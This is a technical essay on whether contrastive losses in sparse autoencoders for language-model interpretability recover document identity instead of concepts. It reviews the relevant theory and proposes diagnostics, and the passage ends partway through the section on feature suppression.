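# Do contrastive objectives in interpretability recover document identity instead of concepts?

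## Sparse autoencoders and contrastive losses

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one of the main tools for studying what language models compute. An SAE is a small second network, trained without labeled text, that rewrites the model's internal activations as a short list of features that researchers hope people can name. Some recent versions add a contrastive loss, an objective used for longer in image and speech research, which makes the features similar for text from the same place and different for text from different places. Researchers hope the resulting features will track what a passage is about. But features that only identify which document a passage came from would also satisfy the objective, and there is still little direct evidence about which kind this training produces.

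### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation for "bank" near the end of a mortgage contract can reflect both the word itself and the fact that the text is a contract in English.

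The neuron, a unit inside a layer that outputs one number, is the natural first thing to inspect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic (2022) had already reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. The usual explanation became superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron therefore takes part in representing many properties. Work from late 2026 disputes this picture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that a neuron's strongest firings are about as consistent in meaning as learned features, though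 its weaker firings remain mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that most neurons have a single dominant role, and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its original evidence.

If a combination of neurons represents a property, we can look for it as a direction, meaning a unit vector in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to such directions. If so, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, collects evidence that some concepts work this way, along with a fair number of counterexamples, and treats the hypothesis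 as a useful approximation that fails in some settings.

### From an activation to a few features

An SAE finds directions by learning to rebuild activations out of them. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, it approximates an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The full set of directions is the dictionary. It has more entries than the activation has numbers, which means that many different sums would give the same vector. What makes the problem tractable is the demand that nearly all the strengths be zero.

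A sparse autoencoder starts with an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. This gives one candidate strength per feature. The list of all the strengths for a token is called its code.

Most of the strengths in the code must then be set to zero. Early SAEs encouraged this by penalizing the size of the strengths, which also shrank the ones that should have been kept. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. Each token gets $k$ features on average, but a token with more to represent can have more. In the paper's experiments, the number of features per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in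 the batch.

Finally, the decoder multiplies each surviving strength by its direction and sums the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The training loss is the squared distance $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$, plus a small auxiliary term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: A, for text about plants, with direction (1, 0); B, for plural nouns, with direction (0, 1); and C, for French, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes dot products with these same directions and has no biases. The token "leaves" in a botany text has the activation (2, 1). Its dot products are 2 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C, which the encoder sets to zero. If the SAE can keep two features, the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction. If it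 can keep only one, it keeps A and returns (2, 0), with a loss of 1.

A second token in the batch has the faint activation (−0.3, −0.4), and only C fires on it, at strength 0.5. With a budget of one feature per token, the total loss is 1, all of it from "leaves". BatchTopK with the same average budget keeps the two largest strengths in the batch, both on "leaves". It keeps no feature for the faint token, so the total loss is 0.25.

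Real dictionaries are much larger. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a contrastive term to this design. Its SAE represents each 2,304-number activation from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features, of which an average of 20 are active per token.

Large dictionaries bring a problem of their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature for female words and names. In a bigger dictionary a separate feature for the name "Lily" appears, and because one active feature is cheaper than two, the general feature stops firing on "Lily". It now means "female words except Lily", which is a poor thing to rely on. Their remedy is to nest dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ features must reconstruct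 the activation as well as they can alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full size, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\,\mathbf{f}_{0:m}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b})\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, the subscript $0{:}m$ means "the first $m$ features only", the columns of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and the last term is the auxiliary one. Suppose the innermost dictionary in the toy case has room for one feature. Putting A there gives a loss of 1 on the token "leaves", while putting B there gives a loss of 4. Over a whole corpus, the early places go to the features that reduce the error most on the most tokens, and these tend to be broad. Broad here means useful for reconstruction, since nothing in the formula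 refers to meaning. Matryoshka training makes overall reconstruction slightly worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists it among the improvements in its second release of SAEs, although the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

Reconstruction and sparsity do not determine a single dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. An extra loss term, such as a contrastive loss, could therefore change which features the SAE learns.

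### Naming and testing the features

A trained SAE yields thousands of unlabeled features. The oldest way to label one is to collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and see what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automate this with other language models. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens of text, then show an explainer model 40 snippets on which the feature fires, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked. The explainer writes a short description, which a scorer model uses in two tests on new snippets. In detection, the scorer predicts which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked. A description that gets the words right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both.

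The choice of snippets matters. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from snippets where the feature fired most strongly were crisp but missed much of what it responded to. Snippets from the whole range of strengths sometimes led to descriptions too vague to be useful. They also expected their pipeline to do poorly on features that stay active over long stretches, since 32 tokens is a narrow window. This limitation matters here because a contrastive loss over documents would encourage features that stay active throughout a document. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more active procedure, in which an AI agent proposes an explanation and writes passages that should and should not trigger the feature, some of them deliberately misleading. The agent then runs the passages through the SAE and revises the explanation,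 by default up to three times.

To train a probe, a researcher takes text with known labels, such as the subject of each passage, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations or from the SAE's features. A sparse probe is limited to a handful of features, which tests whether the SAE has concentrated the information in a few features. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it or that the probe has found the labelled property rather than something correlated with it. Barez and colleagues explain that one partial check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of the accuracy remains.

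Shabalin and Piotrowski report a case in which probe scores were misleading. They searched for individual neurons that could detect particular two-word phrases, 1,500 of them, and the neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when they looked at the passage on which each chosen neuron fired most strongly, the neuron was firing on the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for features from a learned dictionary, a difference that the probe scores alone barely reflected.

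### Contrastive learning

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) applies contrastive learning to photos. The method makes two randomly cropped and altered copies of each photo in a batch. Two crops of the same dog photo are a positive pair, and the crops of all the other photos are the negatives. Training makes the codes of the two dog crops more similar to each other and less similar to the codes of the negatives. In a batch of 8,192 photos, each pair has 16,382 negatives. Without negatives, the model could match every pair perfectly by giving every picture the same code.

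The usual loss for this is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, framed as a multiple-choice problem: given $N$ candidates, find the true partner. In a common form, the loss for example $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

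Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the code of the example and $\mathbf{z}_i^{+}$ is the code of its partner. The partners of the other examples in the batch, $\mathbf{z}_j^{+}$ with $j \neq i$, are the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. SAE codes have no negative entries, so their similarity is 0 exactly when the two tokens share no active feature. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right partner. Guessing at random gives a probability of $1/N$ and a loss of $\log N$.

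The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight the loss gives to negatives that are similar to the example. If one negative has similarity 0.7 to the example and another has 0.1, the first weighs about 1.8 times as much as the second in the sum at $\tau = 1$, and about 400 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls the loss "hardness-aware" for this reason. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the example. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that a high temperature weights all the negatives almost equally.

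Van den Oord and colleagues show that $\log N$ minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two halves of a pair, which is how much one half tells us about the other. They hoped the loss would favour "slow features", which persist over many steps of a signal, such as the objects in an image or the story line of a book. But mutual information measures only how much information the halves share, regardless of what that information is about.

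Chen and colleagues found this problem in photographs. Crops of one picture tend to have similar colours, and they observed that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell pictures apart. A network could therefore match the dog crops by the green of the lawn and learn little about dogs. They conjectured that this was a serious weakness of using cropping alone, so they also distorted the colours of the crops at random. As they raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting codes rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. For a network trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.0% to 75.7%. This fits the idea that the distortion helped by removing a shortcut, not just by improving the training data.

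A contrastive loss for sparse autoencoders can use tokens instead of crops, with tokens from the same document as positives and tokens from other documents as negatives. For example, the positive pair might be two neighbouring tokens from a mortgage contract, with negatives from a recipe, a physics forum and a Python file. A feature for legal obligation would identify the matching token, but so would a feature for numbered clauses, or one that responds to traces of the borrower's name and fires on no other document in the corpus. This batch therefore doesn't determine which of these features the autoencoder will learn.

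## What separates a concept from document identity

Three features could pick out the mortgage contract. The legal obligation feature would also fire on leases and statutes, and the numbered clauses feature would also fire on a washing-machine manual, but the feature for the borrower's name would fire only on the contract. Describing this difference exactly requires a model of what an activation contains.

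Bhalla and colleagues use a model with two parts. High-level variables, such as meaning and the speaker's intent, stay roughly the same along a passage. Low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, belong to a single token. Many things a researcher might want to find fall in between: a lie may last for one sentence of a long and otherwise honest letter. A third kind of variable makes room for them:

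$$\mathbf{x}_t = g(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}_t, \mathbf{u}_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $g$ is the language model's computation. The document-constant variables $\mathbf{c}$ include subject, source, format, language and author. The variables $\mathbf{v}_t$ change within a document, such as the current claim and whether it is true. The token details $\mathbf{u}_t$ include the word itself and its part of speech. Which group a variable belongs to depends on the corpus. For example, subject is constant in an encyclopedia entry but changes several times in a news bulletin.

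Document identity is the information that distinguishes one document from the others. If $D$ is a document's number in the corpus, a code carries document identity to the extent that seeing the code reduces our uncertainty about $D$. A concept is a property that recurs across documents and that a classifier can recognise in documents it did not see in training. If a borrower's name appears only once in the corpus, in a loan contract, it identifies that contract very well but is not a concept. If the corpus also included fifty of the borrower's letters, the name would be a concept because it would recur across documents.

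The two definitions overlap. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 100 on each of ten subjects. Identifying a document takes about 10 bits, and knowing its subject provides 3.3 of them. A code that captures subject perfectly therefore also partly identifies the document, so features that help tell documents apart may still encode the concept. The remaining 6.6 bits have to come from something else, such as the author or a name.

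The activations contain those bits. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different prompts give a standard language model different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no exceptions, and the paper's algorithm rebuilds the exact text from the activations at one layer. But the proof allows the differences to be tiny, so it leaves open how easily an SAE could use them.

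### Four test cases

An ideal identity code has one value per document, an ideal subject code has one value per subject, and an ideal local-concept code fires on false statements wherever they occur.

| Case | Identity code | Subject code | Local-concept code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accurate articles on photosynthesis | Differs between them | Same for both | Silent in both |
| An accurate lecture that turns from chemistry to patent law | Same throughout | Changes at the turn | Silent throughout |
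| One bread recipe, as a web page and as a letter | Differs between them | Same for both | Silent in both |
| "Paris is in France. Rome is in Spain." | Same throughout | Same throughout | Fires on the second sentence |

No single case is enough to identify a code for subject. If both photosynthesis articles have the same format, a code for format would give the same result on them as a code for subject, and only the recipe would distinguish the two codes.

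The lecture example is also harder to interpret with a real model, because activations after the change of subject can still carry information from before it. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features in their temporal SAE generally changed where one part ended and the next began, but some kept firing in later, unrelated parts. Such a feature might be tracking the document, or it might correctly reflect an earlier subject that the language model still represents.

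How much a contrastive loss penalizes a code that fires on only part of a document depends on how we choose the positive pairs. If the loss pairs tokens from anywhere in the document, a code that fires only on the second sentence, the false one, makes some positive pairs less similar and so raises the loss. If it pairs adjacent tokens, and sentences are 20 tokens long, 19 of every 20 pairs fall inside one sentence, so the same code raises the loss only slightly.

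### What positive pairs have in common

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out which variables a contrastive loss keeps under idealised conditions. Their setting is images and altered copies of them. Each image comes from a list of hidden variables. The content variables have the same value in both members of a positive pair, while the style variables can change. Training looks for the encoder $\mathbf{r}$ that minimises

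$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{r}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big\|^2 - H\big(\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ are the two members of a pair and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the codes spread evenly over the space available. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows. Its numerator favours matching pairs, and its denominator favours spread.

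The theorem is that the best encoder outputs $h(\text{content})$ for some invertible function $h$, so the code keeps everything about the content variables and depends on nothing else. The proof first constructs a code that ignores style and spreads the content evenly. This code is optimal on both terms of the objective, so any other optimal code must also match on every pair and be evenly spread. A code that depended on style would fail to match on some pairs, because style changes between the two members of a pair, and a code that merged different values of the content would not be evenly spread.

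The conditions are strong. The hidden variables must be continuous, every combination of their values must be possible, and the map from variables to images must be smooth with a smooth inverse. Each style variable must change in some pairs, and when it does, it must be able to take any nearby value. The code must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables, and training must reach the global optimum with unlimited data.

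Suppose each positive pair is drawn from anywhere in the same document. The content block is then all of $\mathbf{c}$, and the theorem guarantees only that we recover $h(\text{subject, source, format, language, author})$ for some invertible $h$. Let subject and source each be a single number, $a$ and $b$. A code with separate features for $a$ and $b$ and a code with features for $a+b$ and $a-b$ can do equally well, once each is rescaled to spread evenly. In the second code, $a+b=3$ could mean subject 2 from source 1 or subject 1 from source 2. Neither term of the objective distinguishes between the variables inside the content block, so nothing in the objective favors the code that separates subject from source, which is the one a researcher would want.

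The theorem doesn't guarantee that the scrambling is mild, but in practice it may be. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that linear regression could predict the content from the learned code with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. An SAE's encoder is also too simple to implement most choices of $h$, and its sparsity constraint may make unmixed features more likely.

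The size of the code also matters. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made it smaller than the content block, it encoded a reduced mixture of the content. In a code larger than the content block, the extra dimensions encoded style because doing so raised the entropy.

They also tested realistic image changes on pictures of seven kinds of object. Both images in a pair show the same class of object, so class is content and the code should preserve it. But when the pairs were small crops of the same picture, a classifier on the code identified the class only 14% of the time, no better than guessing, while the same code predicted the background colour perfectly. The background is a fair stand-in for a document's source because both members of every pair share it, and it almost completely dominated the code. Adding colour distortion, Chen and colleagues' remedy for the same shortcut, raised class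 accuracy to 100%.

### The case for training on identity

There is also a good argument that learning to tell documents apart may be a way to learn concepts. It begins with Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into numbered segments and trains a network to identify the segment each sample came from. The only training label is the segment's identity, yet they prove that the network recovers the hidden sources of the signal, up to a few stated ambiguities.

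Suppose two machines hum in a room with two microphones, and each machine is louder in some minutes than in others. A network is trained to guess which minute an instant of sound came from. The best evidence is how strongly each machine is vibrating at that instant, so the network has to separate the two signals. Facts about particular minutes, such as A being loud and B quiet in minute 7, are stored in the final classification layer. The researchers discard that layer after training and keep the one below it, which is shared across all the minutes.

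The derivation follows the same path. A perfect classifier must compute how likely the sample $\mathbf{x}$ is in segment $\tau$ compared with segment 1. Under their model of the sources $s_i$ this is

$$\log p_\tau(\mathbf{x}) - \log p_1(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \big(\lambda_i(\tau)-\lambda_i(1)\big)\,q(s_i) + k_\tau$$

where $q$ is a fixed function such as $-s^2/2$, $\lambda_i(\tau)$ sets the distribution of source $i$ in segment $\tau$, and $k_\tau$ does not depend on the sample. The classifier computes the left side as a weighted sum of the network's features plus a constant. With enough segments there are enough equations to solve for the $q(s_i)$, so the features must equal them up to an invertible linear map. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent, then undoes the map. The order and scale of the sources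 remain unknown, and because $q$ is usually something like a square, the result may lose their signs. In a simulation with 20 sources and nonlinear mixing, the method recovered them reasonably well where three alternatives failed, and more segments helped.

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, make a similar argument for text. Their classifier sees two half-documents, $x$ and $x'$, and judges whether they belong together. If each document has one topic $k$, and its halves are independent once we know the topic, the ideal classifier's odds are

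$$\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)\,P(x')} = \sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\frac{P(x'\mid k)}{P(x')}$$

The odds depend on $x$ only through its topic probabilities $P(k \mid x)$, and we can solve for these probabilities by comparing $x$ with enough suitable reference documents. A closely related code, trained on 116,000 unlabelled news articles, beat word counts and slightly beat averaged word vectors at sorting articles into four categories. The gain was largest when there were few labelled examples.

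The halves of a real document share more than a topic, such as their source, but the algebra still holds if $k$ stands for a combination of topic and source. The code then determines the probability of each combination, and summing over sources gives the probability of each topic. So a linear probe could still find the topic, even if no single feature corresponds to it. But the number of reference documents needed grows with the number of combinations, and if every document is its own combination, the method has to distinguish all of them.

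Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a network can recover the hidden variables up to a linear map even when it is trained to predict a separate label for every training example. They place time-contrastive learning and InfoNCE in the same family of methods. Their proof assumes that all examples of a class draw their hidden variables from one distribution, so a label carries no information about those variables beyond the class. Two articles on photosynthesis would meet that assumption only if they had no lasting differences in author, source or format.

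### Which conditions hold for text

In Hyvärinen and Morioka's theorem, the sources vary within each segment, and only their distributions differ between segments. If each document is a segment, a variable that stays constant throughout a document doesn't fit this model. Language is one example, since an English contract is in English at every token. A property like "this sentence states an obligation" roughly fits, because it varies within a document and is more common in some documents than others. The guarantee would therefore apply to $\mathbf{v}_t$, the variables that a document-level loss seemed least likely to find, if the theorem's other conditions were met, but those conditions are problematic here.

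The distributions must differ between segments, as they surely do between documents, but they should also be steady within each segment. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured activations along texts and found that their effective dimension grew with position and that correlations between tokens depended on the tokens' positions. The preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The theory permits dependence over time but not this drift within a document, which shorter segments would reduce but not eliminate.

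The sources must also vary independently enough across segments. Legal documents have more obligations, numbered clauses and formal wording than other documents, and if two such properties always rise and fall in proportion, the equations cannot separate them. A property whose distribution is the same in every document drops out of the equations, so the method would miss a kind of false statement that was equally common everywhere. Within a segment, the sources must be statistically independent, which seems unlikely for obligations and the word "shall".

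The theorem also requires a smooth, invertible map from the sources to the same number of observed values. Nikolaou and colleagues' result is weaker. It guarantees that different texts give different activations, but not that the sources and observed values correspond in this way. If superposition is right, there are more sources than observed values, so the condition fails.

The remaining conditions concern the method. Time-contrastive learning needs a network flexible enough to approximate any function and, in the simplest case, one output per source. A temporal SAE has a single encoding layer and a large dictionary, and it lacks the final ICA step. *ICA Lens* (2026) does apply linear ICA to language-model activations, but it reports that the standard procedure does not work reliably on them without changes.

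Hyvärinen and Morioka encountered a form of the document identity problem when they applied their method to brain recordings from nine volunteers. They noted that a single classifier for all segments of all sessions "tends to mainly learn the artifactual differences across sessions". They therefore gave each person and session a separate classifier on top of a shared network, so that each classifier only had to distinguish segments of the same recording. The resulting features predicted what a volunteer was seeing, hearing or feeling better than the alternatives did. I find their remark about artifacts more telling for text corpora than the theorem, because documents differ in source and format much as the sessions differed in equipment noise. The remark also suggests a remedy for text, which is to take negatives from the same source.

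### Four diagnostics

A document-identity probe predicts which document a token came from, using the token's code. It trains on some tokens of each document and tests on others. In the corpus of 1,000 documents, a code that perfectly identified the subject and nothing else would allow 1% accuracy, ten times chance. It is therefore more useful to have the probe choose among documents on the same subject, where such a code would give only chance accuracy. The activations themselves contain document identity, so the probe's score should be compared with the score of the same probe on an ordinary SAE. Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test, using probes that predict which exam question a token came from.

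Testing a concept probe on unseen documents means splitting the data by document, because a split by token would let the probe memorise which documents have the label. Splitting by document doesn't remove correlations between the concept and other variables, though. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, the learned code predicted style with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when content influenced style, and 0.07 when the two were independent. So the test set should break such correlations, for instance by including subjects in formats they rarely appear in.

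In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used artificial sentences labelled for domain, sentiment, voice and tense, and varied how strongly two of the labels were correlated in the training data. Probes got worse only once the correlation passed 0.5. Their SAE results also limit what a good probe score can show, because a concept generally took about ten features to capture, and steering with the single best feature often changed other concepts too.

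We make a within-document minimal pair by changing one sentence from true to false and leaving the rest of the document alone. At that sentence, the local-concept code should change while the identity and subject codes stay the same. Any edit also changes the words, so a control should replace the true sentence with a different true one. The same feature should also respond to similar edits in unrelated documents. A feature that responds in only one document may encode that document's details.

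The last diagnostic uses documents made of shuffled sentences. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses such documents as a control when measuring how long features last. Each sentence stays whole, but its neighbours come from other documents. The most useful mixture here takes all the sentences from different documents on one subject. A subject code should stay steady throughout, while a code that follows traces of the original documents should jump where the sentences join. If the sentences come from different subjects, the subject code should jump too. The leakage in Bhalla and colleagues' joined texts complicates this test, because a steady feature may only be carrying over the previous sentence. Putting the same sentence after several different neighbours would show how much of its code comes from them.

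## Why a contrastive loss can stop at the easiest feature

Once a network can match every pair using one property, learning any other property lowers a contrastive loss only slightly. Computer vision researchers call this problem feature suppression, and they developed most of the theory behind it between 2020 and 2023. In their papers, a feature is a property of the input, such as an object's colour, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

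### Keeping a feature or discarding it

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define what it means for an encoder to suppress or distinguish a feature. Each input has several features with independent values, and the encoder turns the input into a code, a point on a unit sphere. The encoder suppresses a feature if the codes have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes it if different values always give codes in separate regions. For example, an encoder suppresses colour if the codes of red pictures have the same distribution as the codes of blue ones, so colour can't be inferred from a code. Most real encoders fall between these extremes.

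A newer definition counts more cases as losing a feature. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the properties of interest in advance and measure how well a linear function of the code can predict each one. The code counts as suppressing features if the best linear prediction of any of these properties has any error. A code can therefore suppress a property it contains, if no linear function can recover that property exactly. This definition suits interpretability better because probes and steering both work with directions. But nearly every real code has some error, so in practice the size of the error matters more than whether the code meets the definition.

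Robinson and colleagues' first result is that the loss itself may not care whether a feature survives. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE (minus a constant that grows with their number) approaches

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is a negative. As in von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective, the first term favours matching pairs and the second favours even spread. Proposition 1 states that, for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum of this loss.

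The proof constructs two encoders that both minimise the loss. One outputs only the colour's value as its code. Both members of a pair have the same colour, so the first term is zero. Colours are evenly distributed, so the codes are too, and the second term is as low as it can be. The other encoder outputs only the shape and reaches the same loss for the same reasons. An encoder can therefore minimise the loss while suppressing either shape or colour.

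This argument assumes that every feature is independent of the others and uniform over a sphere of the same dimension as the code. It also assumes that the encoder can compute any function and that alterations never make two different images identical. The result depends largely on the code's size, which leaves room for only one feature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best code keeps everything the pair shares, but their theorem requires a code as large as all the shared content, so the two results are compatible. It is hard to say which better describes an SAE, since its dictionary is large but only a few of its features are active.

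### How much one batch can reward

InfoNCE also rewards at most $\log N$ of the information shared by the two halves of a pair, where $N$ is the number of candidates, because random guessing gives a loss of $\log N$ and the loss cannot fall below zero. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10 bits. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) includes the same $\log N$ term in its analysis of a new contrastive method.

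The ceiling affects whether the loss favors subject or document identity. Take the corpus of 1,000 documents on ten subjects again, with a batch of 256 candidates from different documents. Random guessing gives a loss of $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. Suppose the temperature is low enough that the code divides the probability equally among the candidates that match it and gives almost none to the rest. A perfect subject code matches the true partner and about 25 other documents on the same subject, so its loss is about $\log 26 \approx 3.3$. A perfect identity code has a loss near zero. The subject code therefore achieves about 40% of the possible reduction in loss.

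In a batch of eight, usually at most one other candidate shares the true partner's subject, so a code that records only the subject gets about 80% of the reward. Larger batches contain more candidates on the same subject, which pushes training further beyond subject and towards document identity. If a code already gives each document its own arbitrary number, also grouping the documents by subject would not lower the loss.

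In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested something close to this arbitrary number. They drew a random integer for each image and wrote it in binary into extra channels beside the red, green and blue ones. The usual cropping and colour distortion left the extra channels alone, so both copies of an image carried the same bits. These bits help to match the copies even though they are unrelated to what the picture shows.

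On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 added bits made the network ignore the colour channels completely. The actual amount of added information was even smaller, because some images drew the same integer by chance. Handwritten digits and the much larger ImageNet collection gave similar results. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a stored queue of extra negatives did not prevent this effect. A lower temperature helped slightly, but gave worse codes when there were no added bits. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected far less.

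Chen, Luo and Li attribute the effect to the limit that batch size puts on how many bits the loss can reward. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed before the loss can reward other features, and at 30 bits the batch would need more than a billion images. I doubt this is the whole explanation. With a batch of 1,024 the loss can reward ten bits, yet accuracy fell quickly with the first few extra bits, when the loss could still have rewarded several bits of information from the image.

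Another of their experiments also suggests that features start competing well before the ceiling. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 pixels across, and enlarged the other from 20 pixels to 80. As the second digit grew, a linear classifier's accuracy on the small one fell from 98.7% to 20.3% for a contrastive network trained at a temperature of 0.2, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. With supervised training on the same images, accuracy stayed at 99%. Lowering the contrastive temperature to 0.05 helped, but accuracy still fell to 39.9%.

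When the digits were all the same size, though, training on images with eight of them scattered over the canvas gave 98.9% accuracy, the same as training on images with one. So a contrastive loss does not inevitably learn one feature and drop the rest, but it did in these experiments when one feature was much easier to use than the others.

### Why training favours the easy feature

If encoders with different features can reach the same loss, something besides the loss must determine which features an encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues tested which features encoders learn in practice, using images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They left out the colour distortions so that colour would remain usable. Across 33 encoders, a lower InfoNCE loss correlated with better recognition of colour and worse recognition of shape and texture. Across seven encoders trained on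 photographs with digits pasted over them, a lower loss correlated with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects.

The researchers trained the 33 encoders with different temperatures and negatives of varying difficulty, then compared all the losses at a temperature of 0.5, which may have favored encoders trained near that temperature. The correlations show that a lower loss can accompany worse features, but they can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of those settings.

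Colour is easy here in the sense that a linear classifier can already read it well from a network with random weights. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact account of ease in a simplified model. Each example has a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not) and one irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest. The encoder is linear, and it is trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE. This loss rewards large dot products within pairs and penalizes the squared dot products between examples in general.

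In this model, an easy feature is one with high variance, since it separates the examples widely. Let there be $K$ features in all, with strengths $\phi_1$ for class, $\phi_2$ for subclass and $\phi_3,\dots,\phi_K$ for the irrelevant ones. The theorem uses the list

$$L = \left(1,\ \phi_1^2,\ \phi_2^2,\ \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}\right)$$

The entries after the first are the features' variances. The division by $K-2$ is there because each example has only one of the $K-2$ irrelevant features. Suppose the code has $p$ numbers, with $p \le K$. If the class's variance is not among the $p$ largest entries, at least one encoder that minimizes the loss still learns the class, but the minimizing encoder with the smallest weights ignores it.

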